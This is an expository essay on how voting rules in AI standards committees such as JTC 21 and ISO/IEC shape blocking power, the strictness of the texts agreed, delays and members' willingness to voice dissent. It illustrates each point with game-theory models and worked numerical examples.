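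JTC 21, which drafts the AI Act standards, is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Each draft has one of the two as its lead, depending on how the secretariat was allocated, and follows the lead's voting rules. The committee can change a draft's lead by simple majority if it thinks the content calls for it. A draft with the same supporters and opponents could therefore pass under one lead and fail under the other.

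In Europe, losing a vote restricts a national body more than blocking a draft does, but blocking can also leave it restricted. Once a draft has passed both counts, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw conflicting national standards, even if it voted no. While the work is going on, a "standstill" forbids members, with a few exceptions, to publish a new or revised national standard that could prejudice the European one. A country that blocks a weak draft in order to write a stricter standard at home may therefore be unable to publish it until the Technical Board releases the country from the standstill.

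In CEN-CENELEC, the Technical Board decides appeals. After a successful Formal Vote, the Board simply notes the approval and sets the dates for publication, unless someone lodges an appeal.

### A voice but no vote

Many of the people with the most to say about AI risks have no vote at any of these stages. For example, a university researcher who studies how medical AI systems fail can attend an ISO/IEC working group as a guest if the convenor invites her, but if no one has appointed her, she can attend no more than two meetings. To stay, she needs a national body or a recognised organisation to appoint her. In Europe, she can also comment on a draft during the Enquiry, when it is public. Even if her national body appoints her, the body casts the vote and may vote against her advice.

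International organisations of consumers or workers can take part in ISO/IEC as liaisons. The most active kind, category A, can appoint experts, attend committee meetings and propose new standards, and committees must treat its comments the same way as those of national bodies. But ISO/IEC caution committees not to assume that a liaison's refusal to back a document is sustained opposition. The leadership decides whether it is. Only national bodies can appeal, so a consumer organisation that disagrees with the leadership has to find a national body willing to appeal for it.

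The voting members also control who gets liaison status. A liaison must be a not-for-profit organisation with relevant expertise, and two-thirds of the participating members voting must accept it. If 30 members vote, 11 votes against are enough to reject an applicant.

CEN and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. Organisations that represent consumers, small businesses, or social and environmental interests can become partner organisations, send an observer to a committee and appoint experts to its working groups. If the committee overrides a partner's sustained opposition by majority vote, it must record the opposition. CEN and CENELEC also encourage these groups to work through their national standards organisations. This brings them closer to a vote, but each national organisation has to combine all the interests in its country into one position. If a country's trade unions oppose a clause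 and its software companies support it, other countries may see only a yes, a no or an abstention.

The European Commission may send observers to the committee, also without a vote. It can't prevent the national bodies from adopting a text it thinks too weak. After adoption, though, it can refuse to cite the text in the Official Journal, which denies the text the presumption of conformity and is in effect a veto over its legal value.

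Outsiders can't easily find out who blocked what, because ISO and IEC bar the media from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on the positions others took there. A consumer organisation whose proposal failed, for example, is not allowed to tell the press which delegation opposed it.

### Coleman's measures of power

Blocking a text and getting one adopted are different powers, and a rule that increases one can reduce the other. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure them separately. His method is to list every way the members could vote and count how often one member's vote changes the outcome.

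A committee of five has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations of yes and no votes. A member's *power to prevent action* is the share of the passing combinations in which the proposal would fail if that member switched from yes to no. A member's *power to initiate action* is the share of the failing combinations in which the proposal would pass if that member switched from no to yes.

Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one combination of votes, when all five members vote yes. Any member could defeat it by switching, so each member's power to prevent is 1/1, or 1. The proposal fails in the other 31 combinations, and a given member could make it pass by switching in only one of these, when that member alone has voted no. Each member's power to initiate is therefore 1/31, or about 3%.

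Under simple majority, a proposal passes with three, four or five yes votes. Three yes votes can occur in ten ways, four in five ways and five in one way, so 16 combinations pass and 16 fail. A member's vote decides the result only when the other four split two against two, which can happen in six ways. Both powers are therefore 6/16, or 37.5%.

The same counting works for a rule that requires four votes out of five:

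| Yes votes needed | Combinations that pass | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 16 of 32 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| 4 | 6 of 32 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 4/26 = 0.154 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 1 of 32 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/31 = 0.032 |

For safety standards, this means that a veto is much more useful to a member who wants less in the text than to one who wants more. A developer who opposes outside testing can stop the clause alone. A patients' organisation with exactly the same veto can't get the clause adopted without the other four. (It might threaten to block the whole standard unless the clause goes in, but Coleman's counting treats each proposal separately and misses such bargains.)

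The measures also treat all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. In the 30-vote ISO/IEC ballot, a draft needs 23 yes votes, and only about one combination in 383 has that many. A sensible committee wouldn't spend three years on a draft with so little chance of passing. In practice, the chair sends a draft to the ballot after judging that the members agree, and countries with similar industries or laws will tend to vote the same way. The measures therefore describe the voting rule and can't predict how often anyone will block a standard.

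The scores also don't reflect how much a member cares about the result, the consequences of objecting, or what happens if the vote fails. Two members with equal votes get equal scores, even if one wrote the draft. Consensus can't be scored, because the chair doesn't judge it by a fixed number of votes. The chair, the working group's experts and the European Commission all score zero because none of them votes.

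## How blocking power changes what is agreed and how long it takes

Coleman's measures describe how often one vote can change a result, but not how strict the adopted text will be. Its strictness depends on what each member wants and what happens if they fail to agree.

### Five members on one scale

Suppose a committee has to decide how strictly developers must test an AI system before selling it. On its scale, 0 means no duty to test and 100 means the strictest tests anyone has proposed. Five members prefer 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their preferred level. There is no standard yet, so the level stays at 0 if they don't reach agreement.

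Under simple majority, with everyone free to propose amendments, the committee ends up at 60, the level preferred by the median member, who is in the middle of the ranking. The members at 60, 80 and 100 would reject anything lower, and the members at 20, 40 and 60 would reject anything higher.

Under a unanimity rule, the committee has to satisfy the member who prefers 20. For that member, a text at 40 is as bad as the fallback of no standard, because both are 20 points away from 20. The member will therefore veto anything above 40, although the other four would accept any text up to 80. Since all five prefer 20 to anything lower, the committee will settle somewhere between 20 and 40.

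Now suppose the fallback is 70, perhaps because an older standard already requires that much. The members at 80 and 100 will veto anything lower, and the other three will veto anything higher. The requirement therefore stays at 70, although a majority would have cut it to 60.

| Fallback | Result under simple majority | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Between 20 and 40 |
| 10 | 60 | Between 20 and 30 |
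| 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 70 |

A veto protects the fallback, so the same veto makes the text laxer than majority rule would if the fallback is 0, and stricter if the fallback is 70. Someone who wants strict AI standards therefore has reason to like vetoes when a committee is revising a strict text, and to dislike them when it is writing the first standard on a subject.

In the second row, raising the fallback from 0 to 10 lowers the ceiling from 40 to 30, because the least willing member has less to gain from a deal. In the third row, a fallback of 20 already satisfies that member, so the committee can't move at all. A weak first standard can therefore make a stronger one harder to adopt later, and a member who wants strict tests might do better to reject it and hold out for more. Holding out is risky because there may be no second attempt, and nobody has to test anything in the meantime.

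Most standards bodies don't require unanimity. If four votes out of five were enough in this example, the committee could replace a fallback of 0 with any text up to 80, twice the maximum under unanimity.

### Agenda setters and veto players

In the model, a unanimous committee will end up somewhere between 20 and 40, depending on the agenda setter, who writes the text the others must decide on. If the others can only accept or reject the text, a setter who prefers 100 will propose 40, and one who prefers 20 will propose 20.

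The setter is more powerful under majority rule. A setter who prefers 100 needs two more votes. The member at 80 will vote yes, and so will the median member at 60, who is closer to 100 than to the fallback of 0. The committee adopts 100, although a majority would have preferred 60 if anyone had been able to propose it. If the fallback were 40, the median member would accept nothing above 80. In the late 1970s, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in the case of officials who propose a budget that voters can only approve or reject. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the further the officials can move the budget from what the median voter wants.

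A veto can therefore protect members from an agenda setter. If the fallback is 0, the setter who prefers 100 gets 100 under majority rule but only 40 under unanimity. Standards committees usually fall between free amendment and take-it-or-leave-it votes, since national bodies can propose changes until the final ballot.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for any person or body whose agreement a change requires. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone would accept, but can never enlarge it. In the five-member committee, only the vetoes of the members at 20 and 100 affect which texts pass. A sixth member with a veto who prefers 50 would change nothing, while one who prefers 10 would lower the ceiling from 40 to 20. A committee can grow from five members to 30 without becoming more deadlocked, as long as the newcomers' preferences lie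 between those of the existing members. But a larger committee is more likely to contain somebody with extreme preferences.

### Trades and ways out

When a text covers several issues, members can trade concessions. Suppose a clause requiring outside testing would leave a developer 3 units worse off and a hospital 5 units better off, while a clause letting developers keep test results confidential would leave the developer 4 better off and the hospital 1 worse off. If each has a veto and they consider the clauses separately, the developer blocks the first and the hospital blocks the second. If they consider the clauses as a package, both agree, because the developer gains 1 overall and the hospital gains 4. The hospital gets outside testing in return for not blocking confidentiality. However, patients who would have liked to read the test results had no part in the deal.

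Even participants are limited in what they can trade for agreement. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, give several reasons why members of standards bodies don't just pay each other to agree. Consumers seldom take part, so payments between competitors could break antitrust law. Payments could also encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. And a member who concedes now in return for support on a later standard has no guarantee of getting it.

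Committees sometimes avoid choosing between competing proposals by including all of them. One negotiation over a modem standard was deadlocked until the participants decided to include both competing protocols. This can work for modems because engineers can build converters between the protocols. But if a safety standard offered a demanding test and an easy one, developers would mostly choose the easy one.

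Members also differ in how much they lose if there is no agreement. Suppose the member at 20 loses a further 10 points without a standard, because customers are reluctant to buy a system that follows no recognised standard. This member would then accept texts up to 50 instead of 40. A large company whose brand customers already trust would not suffer that extra loss, so in the same position it would accept texts only up to 40. A threat to veto is more credible from a member that loses little if there is no agreement.

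Firms often have alternatives to negotiating in a consensus body. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists letting the market decide, following a leading firm, and using converters. Firms can also set up a rival organisation. A committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers disbanded after three years of work on ultra-wideband wireless networking because two factions, each with its own consortium, couldn't agree on a protocol.

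A regulator can change these calculations by threatening to write the rule itself, as the European Commission can under the AI Act if suitable standards are lacking. In the five-member model, though, a credible threat to impose 70 shifts the incentive to hold out to the members at 80 and 100, who would now rather have the regulator's rule than anything weaker. The committee can still agree if its members value having their own text. For example, if each member would accept a standard up to 10 points weaker or stricter than 70 to avoid the regulator's version, they can settle anywhere between 60 and 80.

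### Delay as a war of attrition

Real committees can take years to reach a result, unlike the committee described so far, which reaches its result at once. In 1991 the IEC reported an average development time of 87 months.

Farrell and Simcoe explain such delays as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. In their model, two firms each sponsor a proposal, and each knows the quality of only its own. They can't compromise or pay each other, and neither earns anything until one of them concedes. Each would rather accept the other's proposal than have no standard.

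If the adopted proposal has quality *q*, its sponsor receives *W* × *q* and the other firm receives *L* × *q*. *W* is larger than *L* because the winner may own patents on the technology or have products nearly ready to ship. This vested interest is defined as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, so when *v* is 1, the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

At each moment, a firm weighs what it would lose by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival will concede in that time. If it concedes, it gets a share of the value of the rival's proposal, regardless of how good its own is, whereas if the rival concedes, it gets a share of the value of its own. A firm with a better proposal therefore gains more by waiting and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. The delay is partly useful because it reveals which proposal is better, and neither firm could have expected the other to believe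 a mere claim.

But the firms can lose more value from the delay than they gain from the information. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In the model, by the time a firm with a proposal of quality *q* concedes, waiting has reduced the value of any standard to (1 − *q*²)^*v* of its starting value. If *v* is 1 and the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, the firms lose a quarter of the value. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.9, they lose 81%, and the better proposal can be at most 0.1 better. The process therefore works worst when both proposals are good. Making the firms more patient doesn't help, because they wait longer and lose the same share.

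A committee could instead toss a coin immediately, or let the firms hold out for a while and then toss a coin if neither has conceded. With the same spread of qualities, the model gives these average values for the adopted standard, after subtracting the loss from delay:

| Winner's share compared with loser's | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin immediately | Wait, then toss a coin at the best time |
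|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*v* = 0) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as large (*v* = 1) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as large (*v* = 2) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With no vested interest, the better proposal wins without delay. When vested interest, *v*, is 1, waiting for a firm to concede is slightly better than an immediate coin toss, and when *v* is 2 it is worse. Waiting for a limited time before tossing a coin is better than either. A deadline set at the best time doesn't make every firm hold out for the toss. A firm with a poor proposal still prefers to concede, since a rival that has waited this long probably has a much better one that would benefit them both.

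The coin stands for any neutral party that can end the deadlock without knowing which proposal is better. It might be a government agency that would accept an industry consensus reached before its deadline, a neutral committee member with the deciding vote, or a large customer that picks a technology. Farrell and Simcoe don't suggest that committees literally toss coins. If they did, firms might submit poor proposals in the hope of winning, and losers might refuse to follow a standard that won by luck.

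The model also suggests that holding more meetings won't speed up agreement much, because the firms are waiting for each other to give in. Consistent with this, the IEC reported in 1994 that it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, while the time for preparing and developing the technical content had stayed about the same. Starting work on a standard before firms have products to defend should help more, although the committee then knows less about what will be needed.

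The weakest assumption for safety standards is that both sides prefer any agreement to none. In the five-member model with a fallback of 0, the member at 20 would rather have no standard than one at 60. If the other side insists on 60, this member loses nothing by waiting and may gain from every month without a testing duty, so it will outlast its opponents however good their proposal is. ISO's time limit on projects makes this worse, because such a member wants the project cancelled.

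Even when everybody wants a standard, a participant may be willing to wait for reasons other than the quality of its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener to have a standard than large ones, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals. They also measure performance only by the participants' payoffs, which leave out harm to others, such as a patient harmed while two developers hold out against each other.

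### What happened when the internet became a business

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used the IETF's public archives to test whether commercial conflict slows a consensus body. The share of IETF participants from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. He collected 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once.

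His main measure of conflict, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, was the share of email domains on each working group's mailing list that belonged to dot-com and dot-net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. He reasoned that people from companies are more likely to have products or patents that depend on the result.

Groups with more company participants might also have been working on harder problems, which would slow them down. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment. These go through the same process, often in the same group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. On average, the standards took 774 days to reach their final version and the other documents took 595. Difficult technology or a slow chair should have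 delayed both kinds of document, so neither easily explains the difference.

In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. At that rate, the rise in company participation of about 30 points over the period added nearly eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors turned controversial standards into informational documents to avoid a dispute.

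Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than others, again relative to the informational documents. Simcoe's explanation is that a university researcher who cares about one standard has little to trade, while a company active in several committees or markets can offer concessions elsewhere. If that is right, a consumer organisation that joins an AI committee for a single standard would also have little to trade. The evidence for this gap is weaker, though, because it shrinks to about three months and is no longer statistically significant when he compares documents within the same group.

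Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In the model Simcoe uses to interpret his results, the technology improves each round, and the member with the best proposal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that passes only if every other member accepts it. The proposer can add concessions, such as cheap patent licences. The committee waits too long only if winning brings private benefits and concessions are costly to make. Otherwise, it stops at the right time. Simcoe didn't measure whether users gained or lost from the actual delays, and he notes that slow standards may sometimes help them by making it easier to switch.

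The study is good evidence that commercial conflict slowed the IETF, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the consensus rule. Every working group used that rule, so Simcoe had no comparable committees that decided by majority vote. IETF chairs can also overrule a lone objector, so a rule that gave each member a veto might have produced longer delays or more concessions.

### The cost of losing a vote

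Despite these drawbacks, there is a case for unanimity, and the best-known version starts from the harm majority rule can do to people who are outvoted. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask what rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions the group will face, and compare two kinds of cost.

As more people have to agree to a decision, each person can expect less harm from decisions that others make against their interests. This expected harm reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody will consent to being harmed. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort. The increase is slow at first, because if one member asks too much for a vote, the rest can turn to someone else. It becomes sharp near unanimity, because the group can't replace a member whose consent it needs, so each member has a reason to hold out for most of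 the gains.

The person should choose the rule with the lowest total. These invented numbers for a five-member group show how the choice depends on what a bad decision could do:

| Members who must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Expected harm, ordinary issue | Total | Expected harm, severe issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 90 | 92 |
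| 3 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 80 | 85 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The best rule requires four members to agree on the ordinary issue and all five on the severe one, even though bargaining among five takes a lot of time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity when a group could take away their property or basic rights, and a less demanding rule for most other public business. They see nothing special about a bare majority, since requiring 51% is hardly different from requiring 49%. They conclude in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort.

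Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people not knowing which side of future decisions they will be on. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others will look for a rule that works well on average. A company that builds AI systems already knows that most testing duties will fall on it, so it will prefer a rule that makes those duties hard to adopt, whatever the rule's average effect. Buchanan and Tullock accept this limit, writing that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions in which one coalition has a clear advantage from the start.

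Unanimity also protects only the people whose consent the group requires. If five developers unanimously adopt a weak test, none of them is harmed, but their customers may be. And it protects members only from what the group does. In the five-member committee with a fallback of 0, the member who prefers 100 can block any standard but can't escape the harm from untested systems, which may be the greater harm. Buchanan and Tullock count the value of bargains that people fail to make as part of the cost of reaching agreement, so their method can account for this harm, but when the harm is large it favours a less demanding rule than unanimity. *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, by Rae, goes further and argues that people can't fully escape other people's authority, so no political system can give everyone a right of consent.

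### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Another argument for unanimity is that a government that loses a vote may not comply. This argument applies even if majority decisions would be better for everyone on average. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study an organization with no court or police to enforce its decisions. They assume that a joint action works only if every member takes part, and that members don't know in advance which future actions they will favour.

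Suppose five countries vote on a series of such actions. Each country has an even chance of gaining or losing 5 from each action, independently of the others. If three votes are enough and everybody complies, a country gains about 0.94 per decision on average. If all five must agree, most proposals fail and the average gain is only 0.16. If someone can enforce decisions, the countries should clearly choose majority rule.

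Without an enforcer, a country that loses a vote can save 5 by staying out. The others can punish it by never cooperating again, so the country has to weigh the 5 against its share of all the future gains. If each decision counts for 90% as much as the one before, those gains are worth about 8.4 today, and the country complies. At 80% they are worth only 3.75, so the country stays out, the action fails, and majority rule can't work. Unanimity still can, because it never requires a country to act against its own interests.

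In the model, a compromise such as requiring four votes out of five doesn't help. A country that loses a vote would still save 5 by staying out, and it would have less to lose because a stricter rule lets fewer useful actions through. The best workable rule is therefore either unanimity or the rule the countries would choose if they had an enforcer.

Majority rule should therefore be easier to sustain when governments are stable and the organization makes decisions often, because the future then counts for more. It should also be easier when members tend to want the same things, because they have more to lose if cooperation ends, even though they could also reach unanimity easily. An organization may use majority rule for technical questions and unanimity for sensitive ones, where a losing member has more reason to defect. Maggi and Morelli give the example of the European Union, which requires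 unanimity for foreign policy. They also mention that ISO moved from unanimity to majority rule in the 1970s.

How well this justifies a veto over AI standards depends on whether anyone enforces them. National standards bodies in Europe have to adopt a European standard even if they voted against it, so a member's consent matters much less there than in a treaty that governments could ignore.

Agreements differ in how much one country can undermine them by staying out. A standard for testing medical AI can protect patients in the countries that use it even if another country doesn't. An agreement not to build some dangerous system depends more on every country taking part, because a single country that builds it anyway could undo much of the benefit. Giving that country a veto wouldn't make it refrain, but would let it stop the others from adopting an agreement that might not have worked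 without its participation.

Maggi and Morelli assume that all members are alike and equally likely to be on either side. A country that is home to most of the leading AI companies may expect to oppose strict rules almost every time, and so have little reason to accept losing today in the hope of winning later. Unanimity would keep it in the organization, but extra votes might too. A later paper, *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), models an organization without an enforcer and finds that the best lasting arrangement gives members different voting weights. In some cases this arrangement resembles the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

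## Whether members voice their dissent

A veto protects a member only if she is willing to use it. Suppose an engineer on a standards committee suspects that the safety test in a proposed standard would miss a common kind of failure. If the committee can't adopt the standard over her objection, the others have to listen to her, and the standard's supporters have a reason to ask her early what would satisfy her. On this view, the closer a committee's decision rule is to unanimity, the more the committee should hear about its members' doubts.

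A veto also makes it more awkward to object. Under majority rule, an engineer who opposes a draft standard can vote no, lose, and stay on good terms with her colleagues. If her vote blocks the draft, they lose months of work and know she is responsible. A veto could therefore just as easily lead members to keep their objections to themselves.

Both arguments are plausible, but they support opposite conclusions. Members may also stay silent for a reason unrelated to blame or goodwill. Even when all members want the same thing, one who doubts a text may approve it because everyone else seems to support it.

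### Approving despite a private doubt

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem in juries. In its model, requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury likely both to convict innocent defendants and to acquit guilty ones, and a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often than a smaller one. This differs from the common belief that unanimity protects innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go free.

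The model also applies to a committee that must adopt or reject a standard. Suppose the standard is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Five members have each examined it privately, and each has an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. They all consider rejecting a sound standard as bad as adopting a flawed one. They vote without talking to each other, and a single no vote rejects the standard.

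If all five members voted according to their own conclusions, the committee would almost never adopt a flawed text, because all five would have to be wrong at once. But it would reject a sound text 67% of the time, because one member's mistaken objection would block it.

Now consider a member who has found what looks like a flaw. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, because otherwise the text fails whatever she does. So she should ask how likely the text is to be sound if all four have approved it. Her finding alone puts the odds at 4 to 1 against the text. If the others are voting honestly, each approval multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, so four approvals bring them to 64 to 1 in favour. The text is then more than 98% likely to be sound, and she should approve it.

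But the other members can reason this way too. If every doubter approves, she learns nothing from the four approvals and should go back to trusting her own finding. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing how they vote, members with no doubts always approve and doubters approve some of the time.

Let *n* be the number of members, *p* the chance that a member's conclusion is right, and *a* the chance that a doubter approves. A member then approves a sound text with probability *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and a flawed one with probability *F* = (1 − *p*) + *pa*. A doubter is indifferent between approving and rejecting when

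(1 − *p*) × *S*^(*n* − 1) = *p* × *F*^(*n* − 1).

The left side measures how often a member has a doubt about a sound text that everyone else approves, and the right side measures the same for a flawed text. With five members and *p* = 0.8, the two sides are equal when *a* is about 0.56, so members with doubts still approve more than half the time.

| Rule and behaviour, five members | Chance of adopting a flawed text | Chance of rejecting a sound text |
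|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes their own conclusion | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, in equilibrium | 11% | 37% |
| Majority, everyone votes their own conclusion | 6% | 6% |

In equilibrium, groups are more likely both to adopt a flawed text and to reject a sound one under unanimity than under majority rule. Adding members under unanimity reduces neither error. With 30 members, the chance of adopting a flawed text rises to 15%, and the chance of rejecting a sound one stays at 37%.

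The 30-vote ISO/IEC ballot, in which 23 votes are enough, does much better in this model. Doubters still approve about 42% of the time, but the committee adopts only 0.8% of flawed texts and rejects 1.9% of sound ones. The problem therefore occurs mostly under true unanimity, or under a silence procedure that a single objection can stop, and it shrinks quickly once a text can pass with a few votes against it.

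The result also depends on how bad members think each mistake is. If they think adopting a flawed text is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, we multiply the right side of the equation by nine. In the committee of five, doubters then approve only 18% of the time, and the committee adopts 0.5% of flawed texts but rejects 59% of sound ones. Members who worry a lot about safety will speak up more, though some still approve against their own finding.

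In practice, a committee often revises a rejected draft and tries again, so rejection has less serious consequences and doubters have more reason to say no. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) makes a similar point about juries. If a jury that can't agree leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, or if jurors can communicate before they vote, then under general conditions jurors do best by voting sincerely and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

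### When members can talk first

Talking should solve the problem in the committee of five, because the members all want the same outcome and have no reason to lie about what they found. If they share their conclusions and all vote with the majority, they make a mistake only 6% of the time, whatever the voting rule.

Members of real committees want different things. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect discussion and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

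A committee of two shows why. Each member has privately tried out a proposed safety test. The cautious member wants to adopt the test only if neither of them found a fault. The keen member would also adopt it if only one of them found a fault, but not if both did. Either member can block adoption.

A keen member who finds a fault never gains by reporting it, and sometimes gains by hiding it. If the cautious member found a fault too, she will block the text whatever he says. If she found none, his honest report will make her block a text that he still wants. She knows this, so she can't rely on him when he reports that he found no fault. Her veto gives him the reason to hide it, because he would have none if he could adopt the text alone.

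*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) proves a much more general version. Under unanimity, members can be expected to share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they would always agree on what to do. Other voting rules can support full honesty wherever unanimity does, and sometimes where it doesn't.

They also found that when interests may differ, full honesty is possible only if members are uncertain about each other's preferences. A member who knows the others' preferences can work out whose vote a statement would change and slant it accordingly. Without that knowledge, a slanted statement might push the wrong person in the wrong direction, so honesty can be safer. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, is more pessimistic about large groups. In a model where voters agree on some questions and disagree on others, honest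 communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once there are enough voters.

All of this assumes that members have only their word to offer, and the conclusion can reverse if they hold evidence that others can check. Suppose the keen member has a log of his trial, which he can withhold but can't forge. The cautious member can announce that she will block the text unless she sees it. If he found no fault, he will show her the log, so she can take a refusal to mean that he found one. Her veto therefore reveals whether he found a fault, whereas under majority rule, members who wanted the text could outvote her without ever asking for the log.

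Whether a veto encourages candour depends on what the members are discussing. A developer can document how often a system failed a test, and a committee with a veto holder can insist on seeing the record. A hospital's statement that its doctors "could probably live with" the error rate is much harder to check, and the hospital may slant it toward the outcome it wants.

### Laboratory committees

Economists have tested these models in experiments with groups of students. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey used two jars, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. The experimenters picked a jar at random, and each participant privately drew one ball, which matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Groups had three or six members and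 used either majority rule or a unanimity rule. Under the unanimity rule, the group chose one of the colours only if every member voted for it, and otherwise chose the other. Some groups held a straw poll first.

When the rule was unanimity and there was no straw poll, many participants voted against their own draw. Among those whose ball pointed to the default colour, 36% in groups of three and 48% in groups of six voted for the other colour, compared with equilibrium predictions of 31% and 65%. Pressure to conform can't easily explain these votes, because the participants had no colleagues to offend.

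Groups made the mistake equivalent to convicting an innocent defendant less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts.

This can happen when individuals behave roughly as predicted. Under the model, each member of a group of six has a 76% chance of approving the wrong jar, so all six approve it 19% of the time. If doubters approve at the observed rate of 48%, each member's chance falls to about 63%, and the chance that all six approve falls below 7%. This modest change in individual behaviour removes most of the wrong approvals, but it also lowers the chance that all six approve the right jar from about 51% to 36%.

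A straw poll allows only very limited discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave groups of nine a similar problem with jars, and in some sessions they let participants type messages to each other before voting. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. The experimenters also varied the rewards, so that in some groups everyone wanted to name the right jar and in others some members earned more from a particular colour.

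When participants could not talk, the three rules produced significantly different results, as theory predicted. When they could talk, the differences were much smaller and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Participants tended to write to the whole group instead of to selected members, and generally told the truth about their draws.

In the model, if each draw is right 70% of the time, a group of nine that votes by unanimity without talking should make a mistake about 34% of the time. If the nine share their draws and follow the majority, they will be wrong about 10% of the time, and it no longer matters whether the rule requires five votes or nine.

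The sessions with discussion are the better guide to a committee that talks for months. Experts who draft a standard together have plenty of time to share their findings, so they are unlikely to withhold technical information because of the voting rule alone. The sessions without discussion more closely resemble a national body that took no part in the drafting and has to vote on a finished text, although it can read the other countries' comments.

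But the experiment removes most of the reasons a delegate might have for keeping quiet. The participants were anonymous, had no employer to report to and would not need each other's help at the next meeting. They revealed the colour of a ball, which does not reflect on anyone's competence or loyalty. The experiment is good evidence that people share neutral facts when they risk nothing by talking, but much weaker evidence that a junior expert will tell a large company's representative that the company's favourite test is useless.

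Talking for months also takes time and effort, which could make the choice of voting rule matter again. Under majority rule, a group can stop talking as soon as it has enough votes. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee whose members keep gathering information until enough of them are ready to choose. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. A delegate who wants a proper investigation therefore has some reason to favor a rule closer to unanimity, even if it makes the final vote harder to win.

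### Waiting for someone else to object

When everyone knows what is wrong with a text and any one objection is enough to stop it, each opponent would prefer that someone else object. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose *n* members oppose a text. Each would lose *L* if it passed and would lose *c* by objecting, where *c* is smaller than *L*. They can't coordinate, and each stays silent with the same probability, *s*.

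A member who objects pays *c* and stops the text for certain. A member who stays silent loses *L*, but only if the other *n* − 1 opponents stay silent too, which happens with probability *s*^(*n* − 1). In equilibrium the two choices are equally costly:

*c* = *L* × *s*^(*n* − 1), so *s* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The text passes if all *n* opponents stay silent, and the probability of this is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times:

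*s*^*n* = (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If each opponent gains 5 when the text is stopped and loses 1 by objecting, *c*/*L* is 0.2. With two opponents, the exponent is 2 and the chance that nobody objects is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With six, the exponent is 6/5 and the chance rises to about 0.145.

| Opponents | Chance that a given opponent stays silent | Chance that nobody objects | Average number of objections |
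|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.167 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.189 | 1.6 |

A lone opponent always objects, because nobody else will. As the number of opponents grows, each relies more on the others to object, and an unpopular text becomes more likely to pass without objection. The last column shows that the chair hears between one and two objections on average, whether two members oppose the text or thirty do, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how unpopular a text is.

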